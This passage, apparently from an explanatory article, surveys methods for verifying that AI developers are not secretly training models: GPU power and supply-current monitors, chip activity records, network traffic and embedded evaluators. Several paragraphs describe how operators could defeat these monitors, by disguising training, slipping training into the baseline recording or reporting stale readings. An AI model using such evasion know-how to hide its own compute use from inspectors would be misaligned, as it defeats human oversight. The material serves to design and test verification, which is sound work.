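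The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in the processor's power draw when the software adjusts the model's parameters. The drop occurs because memory speed limits that step. Inference never changes the parameters, so it has no such dip. Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised the training in four ways. Their improved detector caught at least 98 percent of the disguised recordings, and the disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

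*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a way to detect undeclared training without needing examples of training. The operator declares what a chip will do, an inspector records the chip's supply current while it does that work, and software later flags any current that looks different. Across 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

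If that false-alarm rate held for every chip in a 200,000-chip cluster, inspectors would get about 23,000 false alarms an hour. They could instead monitor a sample of chips, or react only when many chips raise an alarm together, since a frontier run uses thousands of chips at once.

The monitor also depends on its baseline recording. If the inspector leaves out an activity that the operator is allowed to run, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, so the inspector will notice the error. If the operator slips some training into the recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can guard against some failures by running known training and checking that the monitor raises an alarm. A working monitor flagged 100 percent of the known training, and a faulty one flagged 0.17 percent.

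All three studies assume an operator who might hide training. A developer that wants people to believe it has paused has a reason to cooperate, which makes the check easier. But inspectors would still have to cover every site large enough for the run, because a meter at one site can't rule out training at another.

### Records, auditors and embedded evaluators

Chips also record their own activity. Gargiulo and Kulp cite another study in which software used these records to identify training with about 98 percent accuracy. However, the operator controls the software that reports the records and could report old readings as current.

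Network traffic provides a separate check because chips constantly exchange results during training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses measuring traffic between servers alongside a registry of chips, but warns that an operator could fool many simple measurements.

The most useful record for checking Anthropic's 14-day wait would be a log of every job that used the new model. An auditor would still have to judge which jobs count as exempt safety research.

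Meters and logs can confirm that a run did not happen, but not why. An auditor would need the kind of internal plans that could settle the Mythos dispute to answer the two questions about cause. Minutes of the meeting where the run was postponed would also help, although managers who expect an audit may write them carefully.

Embedded evaluators are best placed to see such documents. Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access", according to CyberScoop. This access will help outsiders only if it covers compute planning as well as safety tests, and if Anthropic lets the evaluators publish what they find. A developer could help by giving evaluators its training schedule before each run. If the developer later announced a delay, the evaluators could confirm the original date and say whether the chips had been ready.
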